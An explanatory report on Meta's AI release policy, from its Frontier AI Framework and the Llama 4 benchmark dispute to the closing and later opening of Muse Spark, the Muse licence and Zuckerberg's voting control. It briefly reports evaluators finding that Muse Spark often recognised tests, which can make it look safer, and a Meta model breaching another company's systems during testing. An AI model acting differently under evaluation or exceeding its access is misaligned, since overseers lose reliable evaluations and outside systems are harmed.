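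These remarks are better evidence of Meta's thinking than the letter, which Zuckerberg wrote to persuade developers and governments. They allowed for both explanations that people later gave for Meta withholding Muse Spark. By July 2025 Zuckerberg had publicly written that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced, so the policy changed less suddenly than a comparison of the two letters suggests.

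He also said that many investors could not understand why Meta gave its models away and assumed that openness was a temporary phase between proprietary ones. He offered this as an example of their limited imagination. Two years later Meta did close its best model, though it has since published a version of that model.

### The Frontier AI Framework

Patel also wanted Meta to write down in advance which test results would stop a release. Zuckerberg called this a fair point, but said Meta was focusing on present harms such as fraud and violence. In May 2024 Meta signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which AI companies promised to set such limits. Meta responded with its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025.

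Meta (2025) confined the framework to catastrophes involving cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons. For each one, its experts described "threat scenarios", which are essential steps on the way to the catastrophe. One scenario is an AI system breaking into a well-protected company network from start to finish without human help. In another, a small group with little or moderate skill learns to carry out complex laboratory work for a known weapon. Meta then places a model at one of three levels:

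| Risk level | What the model could do | Who may use it | What Meta said it would do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Critical | Make a threat scenario possible that would not occur without this model, in a way Meta cannot mitigate | A small number of experts | Stop development |
| High | Help significantly with a threat scenario, without making it possible | A core research team | Withhold the model and try to reduce the risk to moderate |
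| Moderate | Give no significant help | Depends on the release plan | Release it, with suitable precautions |

A model is critical under Meta's definition only if the scenario could not occur without it, so if a rival had already published an equally dangerous model, Meta's would not be critical. The high level also depends on what is already available. Meta measures how much a model helps by comparing people who have it with people who have only existing resources, including existing AI models. As other developers release stronger models, Meta can release stronger ones too. This makes sense if the aim is to judge how much harm one more release would add, but it also lets several companies each add a little to a large danger without any of them crossing its own limit.

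Meta set no numerical thresholds because it considered the science of testing too immature. Its staff assess a model, and a leadership team then approves the release, asks for more tests or demands further precautions. If a model reaches the critical level but Meta finds other barriers that still prevent the catastrophe, it can also add these to the framework as new scenarios and move the model down to high.

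The framework requires Meta to withhold a model's weights at the high risk level and allows it to do so at the moderate level. Meta wrote that it intended to "continue to openly release models", but its definition of "release" included using a model only in its own products or sharing it with a few trusted partners, so the closed Muse Spark counted as a release.

Meta also judges each model in the form it plans to release, so the same model might be safe enough to offer through a filtered app but too dangerous to publish. Meta could therefore have cited safety as a reason to close a model more than a year before it closed one, though the framework would also have let it close a model for purely commercial reasons.

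### The models Meta withheld from Europe

Meta had already restricted some models for reasons other than catastrophic risk. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* described experimental versions that could work with images, video and speech, which Meta was not yet releasing because they were unfinished. A week before that paper appeared, Meta told Axios (*Scoop*, 2024) that it would release a multimodal Llama, one that handles more than text, but not in the European Union, citing "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment".

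The dispute was about privacy law. In May 2024 Meta had announced that it would train future models on public Facebook and Instagram posts, and sent EU users more than two billion notifications explaining how to opt out. In June regulators ordered it to pause training on European data. Meta complained that they took far longer than regulators elsewhere to interpret existing law. Meta planned to launch the model in the United Kingdom, which had a nearly identical law. The decision was probably meant in part to put pressure on the EU regulators, since Meta still offered Europeans the text-only Llama 3.1.

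The first Llama models that could read images, with 11 and 90 billion weights, came out in September 2024 as part of Llama 3.2. Meta's use policy gave no rights in them to people living in the EU or companies based there, though Europeans could still use a finished product that contained the models. According to Meta's FAQ, an American company can have its developers in Paris work with the models and sell the result in Europe, but a French company may not build the same product. An EU resident who works for a non-European company can use the models at work but not for a project at home.

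Llama 4 could read images from the start, so the ban covered the whole family. By April 2025, EU companies had no licence for any of Meta's newest models.

In November 2024, Meta widened access by letting United States defence agencies and their contractors use Llama, an exception to its use policy's ban on military work. Both decisions show how much control the company kept over models it called open.

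### Llama 4

Meta released two Llama 4 models on 5 April 2025. According to *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), both accept text and images and support twelve languages. The smaller, Scout, has 109 billion weights and the larger, Maverick, has 400 billion, but each uses only 17 billion of them to process a given token. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) said that Scout fitted on a single H100 chip and could take in 10 million tokens at once, equivalent to dozens of long books. Engadget's *Meta introduces Llama 4 with two new AI models available now* (2025) reported that Zuckerberg promised news within a month about a version trained to reason through problems. Meta never released that version.

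The launch went badly because of Maverick's rating on LMArena, a website where visitors type in a request, see replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into chess-style ratings, so a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their contests. Meta announced that Maverick had scored 1417, which put it in second place. Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations* noted that the announcement described the model with this score as an "experimental chat version". The version people could download was different, and users soon noticed that its answers did not match those of the experimental version.

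LMArena published more than 2,000 of the contests. The Decoder found that the experimental version's answers were consistently longer, with more formatting and frequent emoticons, which suggested that Meta had tuned it to win votes. LMArena said that Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. When LMArena tested the version Meta had released, it ranked about 32nd, according to Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, all from 2024, ranked above it.

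Meta replied that it experimented with many custom versions and had optimised this one for conversation, as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reported. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's generative AI work, also denied a separate rumour that Meta had trained the models on the test questions. He attributed the uneven quality users were seeing to hosting companies that had not yet set the models up properly.

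In Meta's defence, it had labelled the model experimental, and Digital Watch's *Meta faces backlash over Llama 4 release* confirms that custom versions did not break LMArena's rules at the time. But a developer choosing a model to download would have assumed that the score was for the released model, when it was for a different version. Meta had also tested as many as 27 models privately on the site in a single month before the launch. Testing many versions and reporting the best result tends to inflate the score, partly through luck. LeCun, who had since left Meta, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the team had fudged the results a little by using different versions for different tests. He said that Zuckerberg was upset and lost confidence in the people involved.

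The affair damaged Meta's case for openness more than a low score alone would have, because the plan to make Llama the industry standard depended on developers trusting it and wanting the next version. Developers also had a good alternative by then. DeepSeek had released its R1 reasoning model in January 2025 under the permissive MIT licence, with no limit on the size of the user's company.

Meta never released Behemoth, its most powerful Llama 4 model. Behemoth had about 2 trillion weights, of which it used 288 billion at a time, and Meta said it was among the smartest language models in the world. It was still in training in April, although Meta had already used it as a teacher for the smaller models. In May The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had planned to release Behemoth in April, then in June, and had now postponed it until the autumn or later because engineers were struggling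 to improve it enough. *Llama 4*, a page of notes on the website of the supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood, gives poor performance as the reason Meta never released the model, which fits the newspaper's account.

Few outsiders could have run Behemoth even if Meta had published it, since its weights would have filled about 4,000 gigabytes at two bytes each. Behemoth's failure left Meta with no new flagship to publish in the summer of 2025. Meta had not yet announced any decision to stop publishing its flagships.

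## Why did Meta close its best model in April 2026 and open a version in October?

According to LeCun, Llama 4's launch made Zuckerberg lose confidence in the team behind it. In June 2025 Zuckerberg began to build a new team under an outsider, Alexandr Wang, the co-founder and chief executive of Scale AI. Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale, a San Francisco company whose contractors write and check training examples for AI developers. Wang joined Meta as its first chief AI officer, as The Next Web's *Meta's Muse Spark is here* (2026) notes.

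At the end of the month Zuckerberg told staff that Wang would lead Meta Superintelligence Labs, which combined the company's existing AI teams with new recruits. Superintelligence is the industry's word for AI that is better than people at almost every intellectual task. *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a hiring spree with pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Many of the recruits came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which all kept their best models closed.

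### The July 2025 letter

On 14 July The New York Times reported that Wang and a few other senior members of the division had discussed abandoning Behemoth, a very large, unreleased Llama 4 model, and developing a closed model instead. A Meta spokesperson replied that the company's position on open source had not changed and it would keep releasing leading open models. The spokesperson also said Meta expected to train a mix of open and closed models, which left unclear whether the best one would be downloadable.

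Zuckerberg wrote in a 30 July letter called "Personal Superintelligence" that superintelligence was in sight and that Meta wanted to give everyone their own, to use for their own goals. He contrasted this with the approach of companies that wanted to direct it centrally towards automating work. He still wanted to share the benefits widely, but he expected new safety problems and said Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

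In 2024 Zuckerberg devoted a whole letter to openness, calling it necessary for a good future with AI and arguing that open models would be safer than closed ones. In 2025 he gave the subject part of one sentence, and safety had become a reason to hold models back. He did not explain why he no longer made his earlier arguments, such as the benefit of having many people inspect a model. He may have thought that they applied to the models of 2024 but not to superintelligence. He had told Patel in April 2024 that Meta might not release a model with a qualitatively different capability.

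On Meta's quarterly earnings call the same day, he gave investors a fuller answer. He said his thinking had not changed much, since Meta had always published some models and kept others private. He again cited safety as a reason for holding models back, as he had in the letter. He added that some models were becoming too big for most people to use, so Meta wondered whether publishing them would mainly help its competitors.

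The letter had not mentioned competitors. Zuckerberg's point about size was reasonable, because a model that fills a rack of servers is most useful to companies with many servers, and several of those compete with Meta. But hosting companies can run a large model and rent it out to everyone else, as they had done with the largest Llama 3.1. Meta also published a model twice that size in October 2026, despite Zuckerberg's argument.

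### Avocado

CNBC reported in December 2025 that Meta planned to release its next main model, code-named Avocado, in the first quarter of 2026 and might keep it proprietary. Some people at Meta were annoyed that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used parts of Llama's design in its reasoning model R1. The day after CNBC's report, Bloomberg also reported that Avocado might be closed, and described Wang as an advocate of closed models.

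Bloomberg added that while Meta considered ending its open releases, its team was using other companies' open-weight models, including Google's Gemma, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Alibaba's Qwen, to train Avocado. The technique, called distillation, trains one model on the output of another, as the Stanford team had done with Alpaca.

In March 2026 The New York Times reported that Meta had postponed Avocado until at least May because it trailed the best rival models in internal tests. Meta instead released it on 8 April as Muse Spark.

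### Muse Spark

Muse Spark was a new model rather than another version of Llama. The Next Web reported that the division had rebuilt its methods from scratch over nine months. Meta said the new methods could match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the computing power. Muse Spark takes in images as well as text, and its "Contemplating" mode runs several copies of the model in parallel on one problem and combines their work.

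Muse Spark brought Meta close to the leaders again. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 52 points on its index of general ability, compared with 57 for the best models from Google and OpenAI, 53 for Anthropic's and 18 for Llama 4 Maverick. In Meta's own tests, which *Life After Llama* summarises, it scored 42.8% on the hardest part of a set of health questions, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 40.1%. It also led on a web research test, with 74.8% against 73.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. Wang acknowledged that it trailed its rivals at programming.

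Apart from a few partners in a private preview, people could use Muse Spark only through Meta's own products. Meta said it hoped to open later versions. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) quotes a post in which Zuckerberg said the Muse family would include "new open source models", but he did not say which ones or when.

*Life After Llama* reported concern among developers, many of whom had built projects on Llama. Their copies still worked but were a year old and well behind the best models. A developer who had counted on Zuckerberg's 2024 plan for Llama now had to move to a Chinese open-weight model, pay for a closed one, or wait.

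### Why Meta closed it

According to Particle.news' *Meta's AI Chief Says Open‑Source Playbook Hit a Wall for Frontier Models*, Wang told Bloomberg that Meta's earlier approach no longer suited its most advanced models. He said Meta had kept Muse Spark proprietary because early training had shown increased safety risks, including biological ones.

This fits Meta's Frontier AI Framework, which allowed that a model could be safe enough for a filtered app but too dangerous to release as downloadable weights. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026), which came out twenty days after the model, concluded that the model's safeguards reduced catastrophic risks "to acceptable levels for release in Meta AI", a conclusion that covers the app but not the weights.

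Apollo Research, a safety laboratory that examined Muse Spark for Meta, also found that the model recognised tests as tests more often than any other model the laboratory had studied. A model that recognises a test may behave better during it, which can make the model look safer than it is. In a follow-up, Meta found that this recognition had affected Muse Spark's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities. If Meta had missed a problem, it could still correct a closed model. In August 2026 Meta disclosed that one of its models had breached another company's systems during testing.

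Safety was therefore a defensible reason to keep the model closed in April, but six months later Meta published a better version of it. The extra safety training may explain the change. The model may also have counted as less dangerous by October, because the framework measured danger against what was already available, and Chinese developers had released stronger open-weight models over the summer. Meta announced in October that the model met its thresholds for release, but it had not yet published the full evaluation report, so outsiders could not check which explanation was right.

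Meta also had a commercial reason to withhold Muse Spark's weights. Three months after doing so, it began selling access to its models, and it could not have sold much access to one that anyone could download and host more cheaply. A company that plans a paid service has to withhold the weights before the service launches.

A paid service can also give Meta training data. Vercel, a company that hosts websites and resells access to AI models, lists Muse Spark 1.2 Contributor. It has the same weights as Muse Spark 1.2 but costs much less, at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.20 per million output tokens. In return for the lower price, Meta may train its models on whatever customers send and receive. Meta gets neither fees nor data from people who run the weights on their own computers.

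Rivals' use of Llama seems to have mattered too, since Zuckerberg raised it with investors and CNBC heard the same complaint from staff. But Meta had let others train their models on Llama's output since July 2024, so it cannot have objected to copying in general. It probably began to object once it had something that competitors at its own level would want. In 2024 Meta was catching up and could gain from pushing down the price of what OpenAI sold, but in 2026 it wanted to sell the same thing.

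Llama 4's poor reception had a less direct effect. It ended the hope that Llama would become the industry's standard, which had been the main business argument for openness, and it led Zuckerberg to bring in people with no attachment to that plan. On its own, though, the bad launch was a reason to keep publishing models, because a weak model is hard to sell.

Wang's preference may have been one of the causes, but it is hard to separate from the others because, as a new head of AI who wanted to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic, he had the same commercial reasons to close a model as the company did. By October he was predicting that open-source AI would dominate the industry, so it is more likely that he was judging which models it made commercial sense for Meta to give away than that he had a fixed dislike of open models.

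The commercial motive is the best supported, because it explains both the model Meta withheld in April and the models it has published since.

### The August 2026 essay

Zuckerberg announced the partial return on 10 August in a long Meta essay, *The Future is for Everyone*. Near the end he wrote that, now that the new division was up and running, "we will resume releasing some open source models soon". He also promised that Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releases.

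His main argument is that AI is safest when power is balanced. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he says, that person could win in court even when they were in the wrong, but if everybody had one, the courts would be fairer than they are now. He argues likewise that a single person with superintelligence could break into almost any computer system, while widespread superintelligence would let everyone repair their systems. He concludes that no single AI could be good for everybody, because people want different things, and that many competing systems should keep one another in check.

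The essay's case for open weights has a gap, because most of the essay is about access that Meta could provide through its own app, such as a superintelligent lawyer for everyone. It describes free versions for billions of people and an auction for those who want to pay for more computing power. But if only Meta holds the weights, it can raise the price, change the model or cut people off. A balance of power that includes the AI companies would require them to publish their best models, which the essay does not propose.

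Zuckerberg then argues for open models. He says that widely used open-source systems have proved more secure because more people look for and repair their weaknesses, and mentions that Hugging Face had recently relied on open models to deal with a security incident. He believes restricting capable models would centralise power and deprive people who defend ordinary computer systems of a useful tool.

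He also expects open models to account for a large share of the world's AI use and wants the United States and its allies to lead in them. He opposes banning foreign open models, arguing that a ban would leave Americans with worse AI. He would rather loosen the restrictions on training data that he says put American developers at a disadvantage. He defends distillation, writing that people should be free to "learn from anything you can observe".

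The essay is less convincing on biological weapons. Zuckerberg accepts that a model that helps design drugs might also help someone design a harmful compound, and he calls for humility because there are few precedents. He would control dangerous materials more tightly and speed up the approval of new treatments. If harmful cases began to appear, he writes, "we should adjust our strategy". That would be too late for weights that people had already downloaded. Wang had also named biological risk as a reason for closing Muse Spark only a few months earlier.

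In the essay, Zuckerberg leaves out several of his 2024 arguments, including that publishing models costs Meta no revenue and that its model would become the Linux of AI. He also draws a different conclusion from how quickly rivals catch up. In 2024 he wrote that they would soon have something similar anyway, so Meta would lose little by giving one model away. In 2026 he again says that competitors copy innovations within months, but he concludes that even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable", which is a reason to wait rather than publish at once.

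### Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open

On the day of the essay, Meta published Muse Glimmer, its first new open-weight model for general use since Llama 4 sixteen months earlier. The model had only 30 billion weights, so Meta gave up little by publishing it, even under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

Wang said at the same time that Meta would publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, which it had released as a closed model five days before. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* explained this as a response to customers, because the cost of running AI had surged and businesses wanted control over the models they used. This analysis explains why an open model could win customers in 2026 that a paid interface would lose, but it does not show what Meta's leaders had in mind.

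Zuckerberg criticised other laboratories on the Sources podcast in September, a few days before Meta launched its personal AI agent, also called Muse. The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is 'quite dangerous'* reports him as saying that some were training more advanced models and "not even releasing them". He named no company, though the interviewer brought up Anthropic and OpenAI. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, contrasts these remarks with Meta's own closed models. The two positions are only just compatible, because Zuckerberg was objecting to models that nobody outside a laboratory can use, and Meta's customers can use its closed models by paying for them.

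Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 that month without deciding whether to publish its weights. On 12 October it launched Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, which it trained at Prometheus, its new gigawatt-scale data centre. Meta said both handled tasks they had not practised in training better than the Spark series did, because their base models were larger and stronger. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, placed them behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on traditional tests and about level with the best from OpenAI and Google. Meta's shares rose about 4% that afternoon (AsiaOne, *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models to challenge Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026).

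Meta released Muse Spark Open, which can take in a million tokens at once, on 15 October. PyTorch identified it as version 1.2, although it came out after Muse Spark 1.3. The release order had led some observers to suspect that it was a newer model damaged by safety training. Lambert estimated that the added safety training lowered its score on the Artificial Analysis index by about one point.

Meta did work to help developers use the model that it had left mostly to volunteers in 2023. It supplied code that speeds up some calculations on Nvidia and AMD chips by up to four times, though the whole model ran only 3% faster on the one AMD chip for which Meta reported a result. It also worked to make the model run on Apple's computers, which The Straits Times' *Meta unveils new 'open' AI model to rival Chinese competition* (2026) called a rare link between the two companies. In his 2024 letter,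 Zuckerberg had used Apple as his example of a company with too much power over others.

Meta called Muse Spark Open the most capable American open-weight model so far, and Lambert agreed that it was, by some margin. The case that it rivaled the leading Chinese models was weaker. Lambert placed it above Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 and near DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but behind Moonshot's Kimi K3 from July and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 from August. He estimated that without Muse Spark Open and a new model from the American company Reflection, more than twenty Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one.

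Businesses could already download a better model than Muse Spark 1.2, so withholding it would have protected little. Publishing it could attract many users, since Western open-weight models draw far more of them than Chinese models of similar size and ability, according to Lambert. Wang expected Chinese developers to use it too and, according to Kitson, welcomed that. Zuckerberg had expressed concern in 2025 about helping competitors, but that concern evidently did not extend to a model that Meta had already surpassed.

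### The Muse licence

Meta wrote a new licence for Muse Spark Open, the Muse Model License. Lambert's summary of it allows a comparison with the terms for Llama 4 and for Muse Glimmer:

| Term | Llama 4 | Muse Spark Open | Muse Glimmer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who needs a separate licence from Meta | Companies with more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out | Companies that deploy the model and earn more than $20 million a month | Nobody |
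| Label on products | "Built with Llama" | "Built with Muse" | None |
| Rules on acceptable use | Yes | Yes | No |
| Models trained on its output | Allowed, with "Llama" at the start of the name | Licence conditions also apply to outputs and derivatives | No special conditions |

The biggest change is in who needs a separate licence. Llama's limit affected only a handful of companies, but the new limit is revenue of $20 million a month, or $240 million a year, which very many companies earn. It counts revenue from the whole business, so a supermarket chain would need Meta's permission to put the model in its shopping app even if the app earned nothing. The licence does allow companies to use the model for internal research and applications.

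The limit's purpose also seems to have shifted from keeping out large rivals to raising money. Lambert explains that other developers of open models use revenue limits to get a share of what hosting companies earn by reselling access. Zuckerberg already wanted such a share from the big cloud companies in 2024, and the lower limit lets Meta ask many more businesses for one.

Lambert criticised the licence, which contains nearly all the restrictions he had objected to in other open models. Its rule about outputs leaves it unclear whether a company can safely use the model to write training data. This fits badly with Zuckerberg's essay of two months earlier, which argued that people should be free to learn from whatever they can observe. Lambert expected many users to ignore the terms and Meta to pursue only flagrant violations. He noted that almost nobody complies with rules about labels such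 as "Built with Muse". But he thought complicated terms, especially ones untested in court, were an unnecessary risk for a company trying to win developers back.

Kitson suggests that the release suits the European Union's AI Act, which excuses open-source models from some paperwork unless they pose a systemic risk. But under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a licence does not count as open source for this purpose if it makes some companies obtain separate commercial permission. Muse Spark Open's licence would probably fail that test, although Muse Glimmer's would pass.

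### How far Meta returned to openness

From Llama 2 to Llama 4, Meta had let people download its best released models on the day they came out. The model it opened for download in October 2026 had already been on sale for ten weeks, and Meta had a better one, Muse Wonder, which anyone could pay to use but not download. Its announcement of Muse Spark Open nevertheless said that "we want everyone to have access to the best models".

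According to Kitson, Wang told Bloomberg that Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons, but wants to keep offering good open alternatives. Ten weeks is close to the two-month lead that Zuckerberg had called valuable, but one case does not show that Meta will publish each model after a fixed delay.

Most developers still benefited substantially from the October release. Few of them need the very best model, and they got one that was far better than Llama 4 and that they could alter and keep. People who worry about misuse object to the release because a model good enough to compete with the previous spring's paid products is now permanently available. Meta advised developers to add their own safeguards, but someone with bad intentions will not do so.

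Meta's decision to keep its next model, the small Muse Ember, closed is further evidence of its motives. Safety is unlikely to be the reason, because Meta had published a model with 816 billion weights less than a month earlier. Ember's appeal is its low price, and Meta would have found it hard to charge for the model if hosting companies could also offer it.

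## How do Zuckerberg's shares give him control of Meta?

Zuckerberg controls a majority of Meta's votes because his Class B shares carry ten votes each, and Meta's charter lets him keep those votes for as long as he keeps the shares.

### The arithmetic

These were Meta's shares on 24 April 2026, as counted in Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its report for the first quarter:

| | Class A | Class B | Total |
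| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shares | 2,196,045,588 | 342,377,716 | 2,538,423,304 |
| Votes per share | 1 | 10 | |
| Votes | 2,196,045,588 | 3,423,777,160 | 5,619,822,748 |
| Percentage of shares | 86.5% | 13.5% | 100% |
| Percentage of votes | 39.1% | 60.9% | 100% |

Zuckerberg had 341,823,978 Class B shares, or 99.8% of that class, according to Meta's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026). He also voted 639,347 Class A shares belonging to Biohub, a research charity he founded with his wife, Priscilla Chan, though he had no financial interest in those. Together these shares carried 3,418,879,127 votes, or 60.8% of the total.

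The two classes of shares have equal rights to dividends, so Zuckerberg's extra votes bring him no extra income. The investment firm BlackRock had 158 million Class A shares, nearly half as many shares as Zuckerberg, but only 2.8% of the votes.

Class B holders have a majority of the votes as long as they own more than one-eleventh of all shares, because each Class B share has ten votes and each Class A share has one. If *b* is the Class B fraction of all shares, the two classes have equal votes when 10*b* = 1 − *b*, or *b* = 1/11, which Meta gives as 9.1%.

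Zuckerberg is a long way from losing his voting majority. Based on the April figures, Meta would have to issue about 1.2 billion new Class A shares, more than half as many as already exist, to end it. If Meta issued none, he could sell about 110 million of his own shares, nearly a third of them, and still have more than half of the votes.

Zuckerberg's percentage of the votes changes slightly from year to year, rising when Meta buys back Class A shares and falling when it pays employees in new ones. Meta bought back $13.4 billion of shares in the first quarter of 2025 and none in the first quarter of 2026. *Meta's forecasts show it must raise hundreds of billions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that he had 60.6% of the votes by November.

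### What the votes decide

Zuckerberg can decide alone who sits on the board, and he can change it without waiting for the annual election. As long as Class B shares have a majority of the votes, Meta's shareholders can act by written consent, where the holders of enough votes sign a document instead of meeting. Delaware, where Meta is incorporated, also generally lets a majority remove directors without giving a reason if they serve one-year terms. Zuckerberg could therefore replace most of the board at any time by signing a written consent. A 2019 privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission gives some extra protection to the directors on Meta's privacy committee.

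A merger or a change to the charter, which sets the company's basic rules, needs a proposal from the board and a majority of all votes. Class B holders can separately veto any change to the rights of the share classes, as well as a sale of the company or a merger that would end their control. They keep their veto over a sale until Class B has less than 35% of the votes. By the same arithmetic as before, that would happen only when Class B was about 5% of the shares, so Zuckerberg could lose his majority and still block a takeover.

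Meta's shareholders do not vote on most of what the company does. Facebook's *Restated Certificate of Incorporation* (2012), the charter the company adopted when it listed its shares, puts the board in charge of the business. Shareholders did not vote on publishing Llama 2, the terms of its licence, withholding Muse Spark or investing in Scale AI. Meta spent $19 billion on property and equipment in the first three months of 2026, mostly without needing outside approval. The company also changed its name from Facebook to Meta Platforms without a shareholder vote, because Delaware law did not require one (Meta, 2021).

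Shareholders can put proposals of their own on the ballot, but these are usually requests, which the board may decline even if they pass.

### Controlled-company status

Nasdaq, the exchange where Meta's shares trade, treats a company as "controlled" if one person, group or other company has more than half the votes for directors. Nasdaq exempts controlled companies from its rules requiring a majority of independent directors, a compensation committee of independent directors, and an independent process for nominating directors. They still need an independent audit committee.

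Meta qualifies for all three exemptions but currently uses none of them. All twelve directors it nominated in 2026 except Zuckerberg were independent, and independent directors ran the committee responsible for pay and nominations. The board may nominate only people whom that committee has recommended.

These arrangements are partly voluntary. Meta's *Corporate Governance Guidelines* require a majority of independent directors even though Meta is a controlled company, but guidelines are easier to change than a charter. Meta warns investors every quarter that it could stop having a majority of independent directors or independent committees.

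The exchange's test of independence is also narrower than the everyday meaning of the word. It covers a director's ties to the company, so a director can pass it while owing the seat entirely to Zuckerberg's votes. Some business ties are also allowed. Hock Tan, who left the board in May 2026, runs the chip company Broadcom, which received about $2.3 billion from Meta in 2025, a few per cent of Broadcom's revenue. The board concluded that this did not interfere with his judgement.

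### How a ten-vote share becomes a one-vote share

A Class B share becomes a Class A share when its owner sells it or chooses to convert it. All Class B shares convert if a majority of the Class B vote favors it, so Zuckerberg could end the dual-class structure at any time.

The charter makes exceptions for several kinds of transfer, which leave the ten votes intact:

- Zuckerberg can give shares to his wife, parents, grandparents, siblings, descendants, nieces and nephews.
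- He can move them into certain trusts, or into companies that he and his family own entirely. He holds most of his shares this way, including 109 million in CZI Holdings, a company connected with his and Chan's philanthropy.
- He can give them to a charity, but only if the charity agrees that they will convert when he dies.
- He can use them as security for a loan as long as he keeps voting them. He has pledged 12 million shares on these terms, and they would normally convert if the lender seized them.

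Meta's charter sets no end date for its two classes of shares, and it does not end the arrangement if Zuckerberg stops working there. Some other companies end theirs after a fixed period, often seven or ten years, or when the founder stops working there. If Zuckerberg resigned as chief executive, he would keep his votes and could choose the board that appointed his successor.

His death would not necessarily end the arrangement either. His executor could vote the shares while settling the estate, and the shares could then pass to relatives or family trusts and keep their ten votes each. A professional trustee, such as a bank, could end up casting a majority of Meta's shareholder votes on his family's behalf. Relatives who receive shares could pass them on within their own families in the same way, so the extra votes could continue indefinitely. Control might weaken if the heirs disagreed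 or sold, but under the law and the charter, outside shareholders would have no say in that.

Meta has barely changed these terms since 2012. H2O's *Amended & Restated Certificate of Incorporation of Meta Platforms, Inc*, a page in a free law textbook, explains that the 2021 version changed only the company's name. Meta was still describing the same main provisions to investors in April 2026.

If Class B shares lost their majority of the votes, other defences would take effect automatically. The board would divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, so shareholders could replace only about a third of the directors each year. Shareholders could no longer remove directors without cause, fill empty seats or act by written consent, and some changes to the company's rules would need two-thirds of the votes. A new majority of outside shareholders would normally need two annual meetings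 to take control of the board.

### From the 2012 listing to the withdrawn share plan

Facebook created its Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, in 2009, while still a private company. It sold Class A shares to the public in May 2012. Zuckerberg then controlled about 56% of the votes, some through his own Class B shares and the rest through agreements that let him vote the shares of several early investors.

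As those investors and early employees sold their shares, the shares converted to Class A and lost nine-tenths of their votes. Zuckerberg sold more slowly, so his fraction of the remaining Class B shares grew. He eventually held a majority of the votes through his own shares alone, even though his stake in the company had shrunk.

In December 2015 Zuckerberg and Chan promised to give away 99% of their Facebook shares during their lives. Selling that many would have ended his control of the company. To prevent that, Facebook proposed in April 2016 to give every shareholder two new non-voting Class C shares for each share they already had. Zuckerberg could then have sold all his Class C shares, two-thirds of his financial stake, without losing any votes.

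A committee of three independent directors negotiated the plan's terms with Zuckerberg. The one significant concession it won was that his Class B shares would convert to Class A if he resigned from the company's leadership or the company dismissed him for serious misconduct. Shareholders approved the plan in June 2016, but he had enough votes to pass it himself.

Some outside shareholders had already sued in Delaware. They argued that the plan gave Zuckerberg permanent control with a much smaller stake and gave them nothing in return. They also obtained text messages showing that Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist on the three-member committee, had privately advised Zuckerberg during the negotiations. The messages damaged Facebook's main defence, which was that the committee had bargained independently.

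Facebook withdrew the plan in September 2017, a few days before a trial at which Zuckerberg was due to testify. He explained that the share price had risen so much that he could pay for his philanthropy by selling fewer shares and still keep control for at least twenty years. That was true, but the timing suggests that he also wanted to avoid the trial. Outside shareholders had less reason to welcome the loss of the rule about his departure, which was part of the plan. Without that rule, his votes today do not depend on his job.

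### The new Class C shares

Meta returned to the idea of nonvoting stock in October 2026, six days after it published Muse Spark Open. Hoffman (2026), in *Meta plans nonvoting shares*, first reported that the company planned to sell the stock to pay for its AI work. In *Meta's new class of nonvoting stock lets Zuckerberg fund AI* (2026), Hoffman added that Meta could also use it to buy companies or recruit AI researchers. Because the new shares carry no votes, issuing them would not reduce Zuckerberg's percentage of the votes.

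Zuckerberg also had a personal reason to want Class C shares. He had told directors that he might leave California because of a wealth tax there, according to *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California* (Gerut, 2026). *Zuckerberg owns 13% of Meta but controls 61% of its votes* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the tax could cost him $12 billion. He could pay it by selling Class C shares instead of Class B.

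Neither cause put his control in immediate danger. Gerut found in a Meta filing that the company could have raised about $700 billion by selling ordinary shares before Zuckerberg lost his majority. That agrees with the 1.2 billion new shares calculated above, at about $575 each. At that price, selling about 21 million of his own shares to raise $12 billion would have left him with 59% of the votes, or about 58% if he also had to sell shares to cover the tax on the sale.

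The new shares matter more in the long run. Rijo expects Meta to need hundreds of billions of dollars for AI, and Zuckerberg may want to sell more stock for his philanthropy. With only Class A and Class B, selling stock for either purpose would gradually bring him closer to the one-eleventh threshold. Class C shares have no votes, so Meta can issue any number of them and Zuckerberg can sell all of his without affecting the outcome of an election. He must still stay above the threshold for Class A and Class B shares, but his stake in the whole company can fall below it.

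Union pension funds and other shareholders sued Zuckerberg and the directors in Delaware to stop the non-voting share plan, according to Law360's *Meta Investors Say No-Vote Stock Plan Benefits Zuckerberg*. Their complaint resembles a 2016 complaint. The plaintiffs wrote that "Zuckerberg has always been fixated with his control" (quoted in Dina, 2026, *Meta shareholders sue Zuckerberg to block his non-voting share plan*).

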